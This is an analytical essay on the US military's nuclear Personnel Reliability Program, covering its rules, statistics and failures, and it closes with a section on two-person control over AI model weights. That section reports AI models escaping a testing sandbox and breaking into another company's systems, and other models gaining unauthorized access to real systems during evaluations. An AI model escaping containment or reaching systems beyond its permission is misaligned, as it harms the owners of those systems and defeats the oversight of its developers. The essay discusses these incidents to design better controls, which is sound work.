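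Supervisors, clinics, base police and family support offices report to the certifying official too. The Air Force's criminal investigators must tell him about anything relevant they find. In the Navy, investigators notify the next command up, which informs the official. He does not have to suspend a sailor just because an investigation has begun. That seems reasonable, since many investigations find nothing and a sudden suspension might warn a suspect.

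Clearance checks continue even if no one notices a change in the sergeant. The government enrolls people with clearances in continuous vetting, an automated search of criminal, financial and other records, and the base security office passes on incidents that might call for a suspension. The sergeant must also complete a new security questionnaire every five years. The drug test comes only once each calendar year, so someone tested in January of one year and December of the next would go almost two years between tests.

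The Air Force wants every report to reach the certifying official before the person next performs nuclear duty, but it gives medical staff five working days to review the online questionnaires that people in the program fill in for the clinic.

This flow of information stops when people go away. If the sergeant spends more than 60 days on leave or deployment where nobody can evaluate her, the Air Force screens her personnel and health records for that period when she returns, and the certifying official interviews her before she resumes nuclear duty. Reservists and members of the National Guard lose their active status after 75 days without nuclear duty or training, so a reservist who trains once a month could miss one session but not two. The people who control entry to the weapons are told at once when someone loses active status, and that person goes through the same screening and interview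 to regain it. The Navy rescreens people after only 30 days of temporary duty elsewhere.

The Air Force can certify people whose jobs always keep them out of their commander's sight, but the certifying official has to submit a plan for getting the same confidence in them by other means, such as extra interviews, credit checks or calls to a civilian employer. A senior official at Air Force headquarters must approve the plan.

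### A sedating prescription

Suppose the sergeant strains her back, and a doctor at the base clinic prescribes a sedating muscle relaxant. The competent medical authority, the clinician who advises on reliability, decides whether the drug could impair her ability to make critical decisions. If it could, the clinic must immediately notify her certifying official or his designee. The clinic can say that she will be taking a sedating drug for ten days, without describing the injury.

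As with certification, the certifying official decides whether to suspend her. If he does, he must tell her and her supervisor why. The base security office checks whether it must also inform the military's insider-threat program, which is presumably unnecessary for a strained back. She stops working on warheads and no longer counts as a member of a two-person team, but she can do other work in the squadron.

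When someone is suspended while taking a sedative for a back injury, the certifying official can return her to duty once she has finished the pills, without certifying her again. The Navy requires a clinician to evaluate people suspended on medical grounds before they return, a sensible precaution because a patient may misjudge whether a sedative has worn off. If her back does not heal, the first suspension can last up to three months, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a total of one year. By then he must have returned her to duty or decertified her. The Navy normally delays a suspended sailor's transfer until it has settled the matter, which keeps a command from passing an unresolved case to another.

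Monitoring works much less well when a certified person gets medical treatment off base. If a dentist in town prescribes her an opioid on a Friday, nobody on the base knows until she reports it and hands over the paperwork. If she doesn't report it, her partner might notice that she is slow on Monday, but the yearly drug test is unlikely to fall in that week.

The certifying official must suspend anyone involved in an alcohol-related incident or diagnosed with an alcohol use disorder, and must suspend anyone suspected of suicidal behavior until a mental health assessment is complete.

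The Defense Department lets victims of sexual assault report the crime confidentially. They must still tell the clinician about anything that could affect their work, but the clinician can recommend a suspension without revealing the assault. This protects the victim's privacy fairly well, although an unexplained suspension may attract attention in a small unit.

### Decertification and the way back

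Suspension is for a problem that will probably pass. Decertification is for someone who no longer meets the program's standards, and the Navy adds that the reasons should be unlikely to go away soon. To start decertification, the certifying official gives the person written reasons within 15 working days of deciding. In the Navy, the person can also make a statement.

The reviewing official then has 15 working days to decide. He can ask the certifying official, the clinician or the person concerned for more information. If he approves, the decertification goes on the person's permanent record. If he disagrees, the Air Force destroys the case file so that the rejected accusation is not passed on to the person's next base.

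A certifying official can end a suspension alone, but reversing a decertification is much harder. The Defense Department leaves that decision to the heads of the services and other components. In the Air Force, these requests take the same route through the chain of command as requests for reconsideration. The original problem must have gone away or become manageable. Someone decertified for an alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment, strictly follow an aftercare program for a year, and get a favorable prognosis. Anyone approved must then repeat the whole initial screening.

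The Navy handles requests to return separately from appeals against the original decision. Any level of command can turn down a request to return. Commanders can recommend rejecting an appeal but can't stop it from reaching the office that runs the Navy's submarine missile programs, which decides. If the case concerns health, a different clinician must review it. Sailors can appeal at any time, civilian employees normally have 45 days, and contractors cannot appeal. The second medical opinion makes this a better safeguard than the Air Force's procedure, which does not require one.

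Letting only senior officials reverse a decertification makes it harder for a commander who is short of technicians to bring one back too soon. But the commander could avoid this check by never starting a decertification, since his superior does not routinely review decisions to certify people or keep them on duty.

### Why removal is not a punishment

The Defense Department describes revoking someone's certification as "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action". One reason is that many people who lose their certification have done nothing wrong. An airman with severe depression or chronic pain, for example, may be unsafe around a warhead. Another reason is that the certifying official has to be able to act on doubt. Waiting for the proof of misconduct that a punishment would normally require would leave a possibly unreliable person near the weapons.

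Conduct that leads to decertification can still be punished. If a technician drives drunk, the Air Force can decertify him because it doubts his judgment and discipline him separately for the offense. The Navy states that neither process prevents the other. It also forbids commands from suspending people's security clearances simply because they do not want to join the PRP.

The person removed may still find it hard to tell removal from punishment. A decertified sailor may have to change specialty or leave submarines, and guards can lose their whole specialty. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by Congress's audit agency, mentions that the Air Force had introduced incentive pay for some people in nuclear posts, which a decertified airman presumably loses. People deciding whether to report a problem will mostly think about these consequences, even though the department is right that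 the measures serve a different purpose from punishment.

### How the burden grew

By 2010 the Air Force had made the PRP much stricter than the Defense Department required. A permanent task force of the Defense Science Board spent several months that year assessing the Air Force's nuclear units. Its *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) praised the crews as professional and disciplined. It also reported that some of the extraordinary measures adopted after Minot were becoming counterproductive, and that people in the units felt their leaders trusted them less than their work deserved.

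The Defense Science Board thought the Air Force kept reexamining the histories of people in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) because it was pursuing absolute assurance about each person, according to *Defense Science Board*, Kristensen's summary for the Federation of American Scientists. Information that was only potentially disqualifying led to temporary decertification until someone established that the person was still reliable.

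The board gave medical care as an example. When an Air Force clinic referred someone to an off-base civilian doctor, the Air Force automatically suspended that person from nuclear duty, "regardless of the nature of the referral". The person then had to report to the base's medical staff to be reinstated. The rule had some logic, because the base could not control what a civilian doctor prescribed, but it treated a referral for a rash the same as one for psychosis. The board recommended that the Air Force reduce its restrictions and monitoring to what the Defense Department required.

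Inspections seem to have been part of the cause. The Air Force had inspected its nuclear units much more heavily since Minot, and Kristensen reports that 80 or 90 inspectors might visit a squadron in Europe with fewer than 150 people. A commander would not want an inspector to find a medical note he had ignored, so suspending people too often was safer for him than suspending them too rarely. After the board published a follow-up study, Major General Garrett Harencak, who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Staff, called the program "overly bureaucratic" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Healthy Crew* and linked this to people's wish to pass inspections.

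The PRP became such a burden after Minot even though investigators had not found that PRP certification was the problem there. Each unnecessary suspension also reduced safety, because it left fewer technicians to form two-person teams and more work for those who remained.

### What changed after 2014

The Secretary of Defense ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces in 2014, one by the Department of Defense and one by outsiders. According to the department's published summary, the internal review found that the services were carrying out the PRP in a way that was too burdensome, too technical and too averse to risk. GAO counted 17 recommendations in the two reviews that led to changes in the reliability programs.

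The most important change came in January 2015, when the Defense Department reissued its manual and ended temporary decertification. Under the old rules, officials had to remove people as soon as they received information that was, or appeared to be, a reason to decertify them. After the change, certifying officials could review the information first and decide whether a suspension was necessary.

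This gives commanders more room to make mistakes in both directions. The old rule kept anyone whose reliability was in doubt away from the weapons while somebody checked. Now a commander with too few technicians may persuade himself that a worrying report can wait. Reports must reach him before the person's next nuclear duty, which reduces this danger because he cannot easily claim that he did not know, but he may still make a bad decision.

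The Joint Staff also reduced the department's requirements to nine essential elements, one of which is continuous monitoring by peers, supervisors and the commander. The department included these in its April 2016 policy instruction. Air Force guards used to have to qualify under both the PRP and the Arming and Use of Force program, and a shortage of people with both qualifications made posts hard to fill. In February 2016 the Air Force began to rely on the second program alone, after trying the new standards at six bases and concluding that they covered all nine elements. GAO does not report that this trial measured whether the simpler program caught fewer unreliable guards.

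The Air Force set up its central screening cell, and the Joint Staff revised inspection procedures, which GAO thought might ease the burden on units. The Navy dropped temporary decertification from its own rules in August 2016.

The Defense Department's ban on extra PRP requirements largely settles the issue the Defense Science Board raised in 2011. The Air Force's April 2024 manual is still 68 pages long, but it has no automatic suspension for off-base referrals. It is meant to help certifying officials make decisions more efficiently. Under the manual, commanders should contact headquarters if a rule prevents them from carrying out their mission or looking after their people, and lower commands may not issue their own supplements. The ban on supplements may prove the most useful change, because local rules can grow unnoticed each time an inspector criticizes a unit.

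### Does the program discourage people from seeking care?

The critics' most serious concern is that people might avoid doctors to protect their jobs. If a technician sees a psychologist, the clinic must review the record, and she has to report the treatment if it might affect her reliability. If she hides a problem and never seeks treatment, she is still breaking the rules, but she is much harder to catch because there is no record. The program may therefore tempt people to leave problems untreated, which is worse than having them get treatment secretly.

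A strict program could be less safe if it discourages people from reporting problems. As a simplified example, suppose 100 people develop problems that make them unfit for nuclear duty. Under a strict rule, everyone who reports a problem comes off duty, but fear keeps 50 of the 100 from reporting, and they continue to work. Under a more flexible rule, 90 report, and commanders correctly remove 80 percent of them, or 72 people. Even with the commanders' mistakes, only 28 unfit people remain at work, and commanders know about 18 of them. If only 60 had reported under the flexible rule, commanders would have removed 48, leaving 52 at work, slightly more than under the strict rule.

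The example depends on how much fear reduces reporting, and most of the available evidence is about other groups. In a survey of pilots reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, 74 percent felt the need to withhold major, potentially disqualifying medical information from flight surgeons, the military doctors who decide whether they can fly. Pilots are a reasonable comparison because they can also lose their duties over a medical problem. But pilots who feel the need to withhold information may not do so, and pilots may care more about flying than some airmen care about standing watch over a missile. The magazine also describes a 2019 study of 843 adults, who avoided disclosing health risks more when they thought an employer or insurer might see the results than when they thought only researchers would.

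The military says people overestimate the danger. The Military Health System's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances* (2024) uses data from millions of security investigations to argue that people are highly unlikely to lose a clearance for seeking mental health treatment, but it warns that a mental health crisis could affect one. This is useful reassurance for most service members, but it addresses only part of what worries people in the PRP, because the sergeant could keep her clearance throughout her treatment and still spend months off warhead duty.

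Older evidence also suggests that seeking mental health care voluntarily rarely harms an airman's career. A briefing from Ellsworth Air Force Base, a bomber base in South Dakota, cites a study of 1,205 airmen who went to mental health clinics at eight bases in 2002. The clinics made recommendations that could affect a career for only 3 percent of those who came on their own initiative. But the study covered airmen in general, and those who feared most for their careers may have stayed away. It also counted the clinics' recommendations, whereas a PRP commander can suspend someone for a condition the clinic considers routine.

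Researchers could test whether the PRP discourages people from seeking care by anonymously asking people in the program and similar airmen outside it whether they had avoided care and why. The Air Force could also check whether more people reported problems after it relaxed the rules in 2015 and 2016. If reports rose and decertifications did not, that would suggest that people had been hiding problems commanders could manage because they were afraid to report them. The services already report decertifications to the Defense Department every year by cause, but those figures can't show how many people kept quiet.

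The Defense Department could reduce the fear of suspension and keep its controls by making short medical suspensions routine. If technicians regularly came off duty for a week after dental surgery and then returned, a suspension would reveal little about anyone's character. Automatic suspension for suspected suicidal behavior is harder to change. It probably makes some people less willing to admit that they are in trouble, but a commander could hardly leave someone who may be suicidal working on a nuclear weapon while waiting for an assessment. The department can still speed up the assessment and make it easier for people to return to duty afterward.

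## How well screening and monitoring have worked

The annual decertification counts that the services send to the Defense Department are the longest record of what the PRP does. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, published the totals for 1975 through 1990 as an update to his 1986 study. These are some of them:

| Year | People in the program | Decertified that year | Share |
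|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the 16 years, commanders decertified 66,133 people, an average of about 4 percent of the program each year. (Abrams printed a slightly higher total, but his yearly counts and his breakdown by cause both add up to 66,133.) The share of people who ever lost their certification must have been larger, because many stayed for several years. At 4 percent a year, someone who stayed for four years had about a 15 percent chance of removal.

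Drug abuse caused the most removals, 19,863, or 30 percent. Another 20 percent of those removed had mental, physical or character traits that made them unreliable. Courts-martial, serious convictions or contempt for the law accounted for 16 percent of removals, poor attitude for 15 percent, alcohol abuse for 10 percent and negligence for 8 percent.

The program shrank because the military had fewer weapons, kept them at fewer sites and used more automated security. Abrams found no evidence that monitoring had become lax, and he attributed the fall in the removal rate mostly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military adopted in 1981. The rate stayed near 5 percent until 1983 and then dropped, which fits his explanation if testing took a couple of years to catch existing users and deter new ones.

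GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) gives about the same total for 1990, including 1,800 civilians. The Department of Defense's manual still includes a format for the annual status report, but the department does not seem to have published totals for any year after 1990. The newest public removal rate is therefore more than 35 years old, from a time when the program was much larger and had different rules.

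### Why a removal rate proves little

Two programs of 10,000 people could each remove 300 people a year, a rate of 3 percent, yet leave very different numbers of unfit people near the weapons. If 320 people in the first program are unfit for nuclear duty and commanders remove 290 of them, along with 10 who are fit, 30 unfit people remain. If 1,500 people in the second are unfit and commanders remove 200 of them, along with 100 who are fit, 1,300 remain. Telling the programs apart would require a separate estimate of how many people are unfit.

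Surveys of drug and alcohol use in the armed forces offer a rough check on how many people with a problem the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) caught. Abrams cites a 1980 survey in which 27 percent of military respondents said they had used drugs in the previous 30 days. That year the PRP decertified 4.7 percent of its people for all reasons. By 1988, 9 percent of military personnel admitted to using drugs in the past year and 6 percent reported alcohol dependence, while the PRP removed 2.8 percent for all reasons. People in the program had passed a screening and probably drank and used drugs less than the rest of the military, but unless the difference was very large, the program was missing most of those with a problem.

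Abrams inferred too much from the removal figures when he wrote that the 1990 total meant at least 1,900 unstable individuals were in the nuclear forces at any one time. Officials removed those people over the course of a year, so the number present on a given day depends on how long each had been unreliable before an official acted. If that was three months on average, about 475 were present at any one time, and some of those had only a poor attitude. But the total leaves out everyone the program missed, so the true number could be well above 1,900.

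Some cases that the PRP missed have become public. Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men with ties to the submarine base at Bangor, Washington, killed themselves or other people. Abrams reports that all four had been certified under the PRP and that recent reviews had found no problems with any of them. One was Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine who shot himself in a guard tower. Another was Shyam Drizpaul, a fire-control technician on a missile submarine, who shot two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk and then killed himself, although a lawyer for his family disputed that account.

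Other servicemen had seen warning signs in both men. Jelly had talked about killing himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. According to GAO, his colleagues told investigators that they did not report this because he was always "joking around". Drizpaul's peers knew that he carried an unauthorized handgun, drank heavily and talked about having no problem killing anyone. A senior Pentagon official told GAO that peer reports rarely alerted supervisors to problems and that the rules did not require them. The department was then drafting a directive that would.

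GAO also looked at mistakes in initial screening. Of 54 personnel files at one base, six were for people who had used drugs before joining, including one who had admitted to smoking marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school. The decisions to certify them may have been sound, but the certifying officials had not written down their reasons. GAO visited only four sites, so it could not say how common this was.

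### The base-rate problem

The hardest people to find are the rare ones who would deliberately misuse a weapon. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), a review of lie-detector tests for government employees, explains why. The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test somewhat more accurate than it thought polygraphs were. An examiner can set the test either to catch most of the spies or to accuse few loyal employees.

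The table shows the council's two results, then the same calculation for a test that detects 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of loyal employees.

| Test | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged | Spies among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's test, sensitive setting | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Council's test, strict setting | 2 | 8 | 39 | 1 in 20 |
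| 80% detection, 5% false alarms | 8 | 2 | about 500 | 1 in 63 |

The figures in the last row come from multiplying 10 spies by 0.8 and 9,990 loyal employees by 0.05. The test correctly clears 95 percent of loyal employees, but because there are 999 of them for every spy, false alarms far outnumber real cases. For half of the people it flagged to be spies, the test would have to wrongly flag only about one loyal employee in 1,250.

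The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. An agency that judged the test by its overall accuracy would think it worked very well, even though it missed most of the spies.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. Giving the 508 flagged people another test of the same quality would leave about 25 loyal employees and six spies flagged, so about one in five would be a spy. But someone who failed the first test out of nervousness would probably fail the second for the same reason. Each added test also lets more spies through. The council found no serious research on combining several kinds of screening in this way, though it saw good theoretical reasons to expect it to help.

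The PRP makes little use of polygraphs and relies mainly on files, interviews and reports from colleagues. Nobody has published detection or false-alarm rates for those methods. The council listed background investigations and questionnaires among the alternatives to the polygraph and concluded that no alternative had yet outperformed it. So there is little reason to think that a certifying official reading a personnel file can find a saboteur more reliably than the polygraph test in the table.

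Screening works much better for common problems. Suppose 6 percent of 10,000 people are dependent on alcohol, as in the 1988 survey. A method with 80 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms would find 480 of the 600 and wrongly flag 470 of the others, so about half of those flagged would have the problem. A laboratory test for drugs should do better. Drinkers are also less likely than spies to have trained to defeat the screening, and the council considered such training a serious threat to polygraph testing.

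The council recommended that agencies treat a failed polygraph as a reason to investigate further but never as grounds for action against an employee. That is right for dismissals, but a commander can reasonably act on weaker evidence when ordering a short suspension from work on warheads, because it does much less harm. Even so, suspending 508 people to find 8 would take 5 percent of the force off duty.

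### Exam cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their proficiency tests. The first count was 34 officers (Garamone, *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*), and by late March 100 were under investigation. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), and the Air Force's chief of staff called it the largest cheating case he knew of in the missile force. As launch officers, all of them would have needed PRP certification.

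Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles, gave the results of the main cheating investigation in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Investigators reviewed 88 officers and confirmed the allegations against 79. Data from the officers' phones suggested that the cheating lasted from November 2011 to November 2013. Four officers at the center of the ring sent answers by text message and photograph, and one photograph contained a classified answer.

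Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that 71 of the 79 officers had sent or received test material, three had asked for it without getting any, and the other five had known about it but said nothing.

These numbers help explain why peer reporting failed. Nearly everyone who investigators could prove knew about the cheating was also involved, so reporting it would have meant reporting themselves. A launch officer who had not taken part would have had to accuse a large share of his colleagues, perhaps including the person he would be locked in a launch center with on his next shift. If the Air Force had paired its 190 officers at random, about one crew in six would have consisted of two people from the 79. Wilson said that some thought they were helping a colleague, which may also be why players in the dice experiments lied for their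 partners.

The officers did not need the answers to pass. The passing score was 90 percent, but commanders treated 100 percent as the standard and sometimes used the scores as the only basis for promotion. Crew members took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. Wilson thought fear of failure had also kept people from admitting weaknesses and correcting them.

The investigators concluded that no commander took part in the cheating or knew its specific forms. An Associated Press account in the Observer-Reporter adds that commanders had tacitly condoned some rule-bending or willfully ignored cheating. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, pointed out that three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants. He thought they had probably adopted the standards they found when they arrived. If he was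 right, they would have seen little to report.

Air Force investigators discovered the cheating by accident when they were looking into drug use by several officers, three of them launch officers at Malmstrom, and found test material on their phones. The cheating might not have surfaced otherwise, according to the investigation report, as cited by Newstalk KGVO. Three of the four officers at the center of the cheating were also suspects in the drug case. No one had effectively used the PRP's reporting channels to report the suspected drug use or the two years of cheating.

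Secretary of the Air Force Deborah Lee James said that "if one person had spoken up", things could have been very different. She was probably right, since a single report could have led investigators to the phones. The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership posts, including four squadron commanders, and the wing commander resigned. Wilson faulted the squadron commanders for not knowing what their crews were doing. Squadron commanders ordinarily serve as certifying officials, who are responsible for continually judging the crews' reliability.

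Reporters asked how the Air Force knew that other bases had no cheating. Wilson answered that he had asked every launch officer in the force, as a PRP matter, whether they knew of any compromised tests, and that nobody outside Malmstrom had come forward. This is weak evidence, because Malmstrom's officers had a duty to volunteer the same information for two years and did not, and investigators found the cheating there by searching phones. Wilson said there was no lead that would justify searching phones elsewhere.

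He also maintained that the cheating never put the weapons at risk and that 99.5 percent of his command's 25,000 people did excellent work every day. The safety claim may well be true, because knowing the answers to a test in advance does not help anyone launch a missile. The percentage is misleading, though, because the hundred officers involved were about half of the people at Malmstrom who could turn the launch keys.

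### LSD at F. E. Warren

From spring 2015 to early 2016, a group of airmen at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming used and distributed LSD. Most belonged to two security squadrons that guarded the base's nuclear weapons and missiles. The Associated Press reported the case in May 2018 from transcripts it had obtained of seven courts-martial, and CBS News ran the full story as *Security Troops At Nuclear Missile Base Took LSD*. The Air Force investigated at least 19 airmen and disciplined 14, including six who were convicted at courts-martial of using or distributing LSD. Two others were acquitted at courts-martial, and three were never charged.

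Some of the airmen also used cocaine, ecstasy or marijuana. They took LSD on and off the base, at least twice at outdoor gatherings, and civilians joined in, including some who had recently left the Air Force. The Air Force did not accuse anyone of using drugs on duty, and a spokesman said that multiple checks ensured airmen were sober when they reported. But it is unclear how long before duty any of them had taken LSD. One airman, Kyle Morrison, admitted that he could not have responded while on LSD if his unit had recalled him for a nuclear security emergency.

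The drug tests that might have caught them were weak. The Pentagon had dropped LSD from its standard tests in December 2006, because only four of 2.1 million specimens in the previous three years had tested positive. This was a sensible way to save money, but it let guards use LSD with little fear of being caught by a test. The Energy Department's reliability program had the same gap. In 2006 the department's inspector general found that the program's drug tests did not cover hallucinogens or narcotic pain medicines, according to a later department audit. Standard military tests look for cocaine and marijuana, but one test a year, the current rule for guards, would usually miss occasional use.

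Morrison's case also shows how much initial screening depends on candor. He had taken LSD in high school, which permanently disqualifies a person under the PRP's flashback rule. He testified that his recruiter told him to lie about it and said such lies were normal in the Air Force.

Investigators got their first lead in March 2016, when one member of the group posted a Snapchat video of himself smoking marijuana. At a gathering in late 2015, the group's alleged leader, Nickolos Harris, had set rules for using LSD, the first of which was to keep it off social media. Morrison confessed when questioned, became an informant, and helped investigators collect evidence against 10 others. Harris received 12 months in jail. Another airman deserted to Mexico before giving himself up.

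Only the users and their suppliers certainly knew about the drug use, and all of them would have incriminated themselves by reporting it. It is not clear whether any sober roommate or supervisor suspected something. Senior officials seem to have had no idea. A month before the investigation became public, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, visited the base to check on reforms to the missile force and watched Harris's squadron demonstrate how it would recapture a missile silo.

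The guards switched from the PRP to the Air Force's simpler program only in February 2016, near the end of this period. The Associated Press does not report which of the airmen were certified under the PRP. If most of them were, the stricter program failed to detect the group for about a year, so the switch cannot explain the failure.

*Good Order and Discipline*, F.E. Warren Air Force Base's undated list of disciplinary actions, describes a senior airman who went to the hospital after telling local police that he was having a bad LSD trip. He reported himself, but presumably out of fear rather than duty to the PRP.

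In a more serious case, on July 20, 2025, an airman at the base shot and killed another, Brayden Lovan, with a service pistol. Two airmen who were present later pleaded guilty to making false statements about it. According to Task & Purpose, they testified that they had seen the shooter aim the pistol at Lovan as a joke. All four men belonged to the group that guards the missile base. The case suggests that guards there may still cover for each other, even when an honest account is obviously important, though it was not a failure of screening for nuclear duty as such.

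### What the panel found in Bruce Ivins's records

The Army has a similar reliability program for people who work with dangerous pathogens, and it certified Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at its biodefense center at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI concluded that he alone prepared and mailed the anthrax spores that killed five people and sickened 17 in the fall of 2001. CBS News reported that he died of an apparently deliberate overdose in 2008 after learning that the Justice Department planned to indict him, so the case never went to trial.

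A federal judge then authorized a panel of nine experts, most of them psychiatrists, to study Ivins's sealed mental health records and draw lessons for preventing other attacks. The panel reported in March 2011 that his decades-long history of mental problems should have kept him from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens, according to Lawfare. It also found that information about his disqualifying behavior was "readily available in the medical record" if anyone had pursued it, according to Good Morning America.

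At the Malmstrom and F. E. Warren missile bases, the people who knew kept quiet, but in Ivins's case doctors had written the information down, and those who cleared him did not read it or act on it. Ivins had also told a colleague that he sometimes had paranoid, delusional thoughts and feared he might not be able to control his behavior.

The panel's 14 recommendations included having employers examine medical records more thoroughly and requiring clearance candidates to consent to the release of those records (The Washington Times, 2011). The panel also wanted background investigators to learn to recognize warning signs. The PRP's clinicians already review such records, so a candidate with a similar history should be less likely to pass its screening, at least if the records are complete.

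There are reasons to be cautious about the panel's conclusions. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant who had proposed the panel himself, according to The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. A commentary in The Hospitalist objected to this kind of dual role because it can bias an expert's opinion, and noted that most of the panel's behavioral analysts were not board-certified in forensic psychiatry. Some of Ivins's colleagues still believed he was innocent. Saathoff replied that Ivins had been very good at hiding his obsessions from people close to him.

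The finding about Ivins's records does not depend entirely on whether he sent the anthrax letters. If he had a long history of serious mental illness, an official should have weighed it before giving him access to anthrax. If he was certified only after 2001, denying him certification could not have prevented the attacks, but the official who certified him would still have overlooked that history.

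The panel did not claim that its methods could identify a future attacker. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of its members believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists. Many people have a psychiatric history and almost none of them commit murder, so a history like Ivins's would be a poor predictor of murder. Officials can still refuse someone access if they doubt that the person can work safely.

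### The case for the program

Defenders can reasonably say that the program's successes are harder to see than these failures. Someone who never applies for nuclear duty because of the drug tests leaves no record, and neither does a technician who stops drinking because a partner might report it.

The best evidence of deterrence comes from military-wide drug testing. Abrams reports that early surveys had found similar levels of drug use among civilians and service members. By 1985, 13.7 percent of service members aged 18 to 25 had used a drug in the past 30 days, compared with 29 percent of civilians the same age. Testing and strict punishment are the obvious explanation. Alcohol is legal and harder to test for. Average drinking in the military fell by about a third between 1980 and 1988, but the rate of alcohol dependence hardly changed. The threat of removal seems to work better when testing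 can detect the behavior.

The National Research Council thought even polygraphs probably deter some violations, discourage some bad applicants and prompt some people to confess. These effects depend on people believing the test works, not on its accuracy. But that belief can also make managers careless about other precautions, as trust in vetted colleagues may have done at Minot.

The program's defenders can also point to the thousands of drug users and heavy drinkers it removed from work around nuclear weapons, even if some of the 66,133 decertifications were mistakes. Temporary removals may matter more. GAO noted that the program encouraged people to take themselves off nuclear duty when stress, illness or an emotional problem might affect their judgment. Doing so could prevent an accident with little disruption. The Defense Department does not appear to have published counts of these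 cases, so this benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

Early removal also depends on commanders being able to spare people. Abrams quotes a warning that commanders short of staff had sometimes assigned mentally unstable people to short-term nuclear duties, and would undoubtedly do so again. His paper is old, but squadrons are still short of staff.

The defenders' most striking argument is that no one is publicly known to have used an American nuclear weapon without authority. The PRP dates from the early 1960s, so this record covers more than 60 years. It rules out a high risk: if the chance of unauthorized use had been 10 percent a year, a clean record this long would be very unlikely. But if the chance had been 1 percent a year, which most people would consider intolerable, the odds of going 64 years without unauthorized use would still be slightly better than even.

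The clean record also reflects the other controls, since locks, codes, guards and the two-person rule could have stopped an unreliable person whom the PRP had missed. Britain is a rough comparison. Abrams wrote in 1991 that it did no special screening of its nuclear weapons personnel beyond the normal tests of fitness for military service, and that its weapons had no permissive action links. No unauthorized use of a British weapon is publicly known either. Britain had far fewer weapons and people, and so fewer chances for something to go wrong, but its experience makes it harder to credit screening for the American record.

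Dumas (2001) argued that no program of this kind can remove the danger. Boredom, routine, isolation, prolonged high stress, and alcohol or drug use cause serious failures of reliability, and he thought that making people act in groups does not by itself protect against error, illness or malice. Several of these pressures come from the work itself, so they affect people who were reliable when they were certified. Dumas accepted that practical steps can reduce the risk, but concluded that only eliminating the weapons would eliminate the possibility of catastrophe. That conclusion is correct, but any country that keeps the weapons still has to decide which steps reduce the risk most.

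By 1991 the Defense Department described the PRP as a peacetime program and warned that following its procedures in wartime "may be impractical". Abrams took this to mean that in a war or crisis, unscreened people might end up in control of nuclear weapons.

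## Two-person control over unreleased AI models

Developers of advanced AI also employ people who could do great harm by misusing their access. At least one company, Anthropic, now requires two people to agree before anyone can access the weights of its Claude models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that someone who stole them could run the model on other computers, beyond the reach of the company's monitoring and safeguards.

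An unreleased model is one that its developer uses or tests internally but has not made public. Some are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had no current plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Developers usually know less about unreleased models than about released ones, and they often test them with the safeguards off. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

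The danger can come from the model as well as from the staff. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model OpenAI has not publicly named played a key role in the attack, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it.

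### Which acts resemble work on a weapon

The military requires two people for any act on a nuclear weapon. An AI developer could not require two people for every use of its newest models, because its staff use them all day for ordinary work such as writing code. It has to limit the rule to acts that could do serious harm and are rare enough for a second person to review each one. The frequencies in this table are rough judgments and will differ between companies.

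| Act | Possible harm | Frequency | Value of a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Theft of the whole model, with no way to recall the copy | Rare for people, constant for the servers that run the model | High for people's requests |
| Switching off safeguards | A model that will help build weapons or attack other computers | Occasional, mostly for testing | High |
| Starting a large training run | A more dangerous model, or harm done by the model during training | Rare | High at the start, low while the run continues |
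| Widening internal access | More people and programs able to misuse the model | Occasional | High |
| Everyday prompting | A harmful request among many ordinary ones | Thousands a day or more | Low |

Copying a model's weights is the closest match to taking a warhead out of storage. Switching off safeguards is harder to judge, because testers can't measure how well a model could attack a computer if it refuses to try. But on 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. A configuration mistake had left an outside organization's test environment open to the internet. A second person could have asked for proof that the environment was isolated before anyone switched off the safeguards.

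A second person can help only if a step requires approval. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that such a rule might not have prevented. If the filters were missing from the contractors' systems and nobody had to ask for their removal, requiring approval for removals would have had no effect. An approval requirement works better when the safeguards are on by default.

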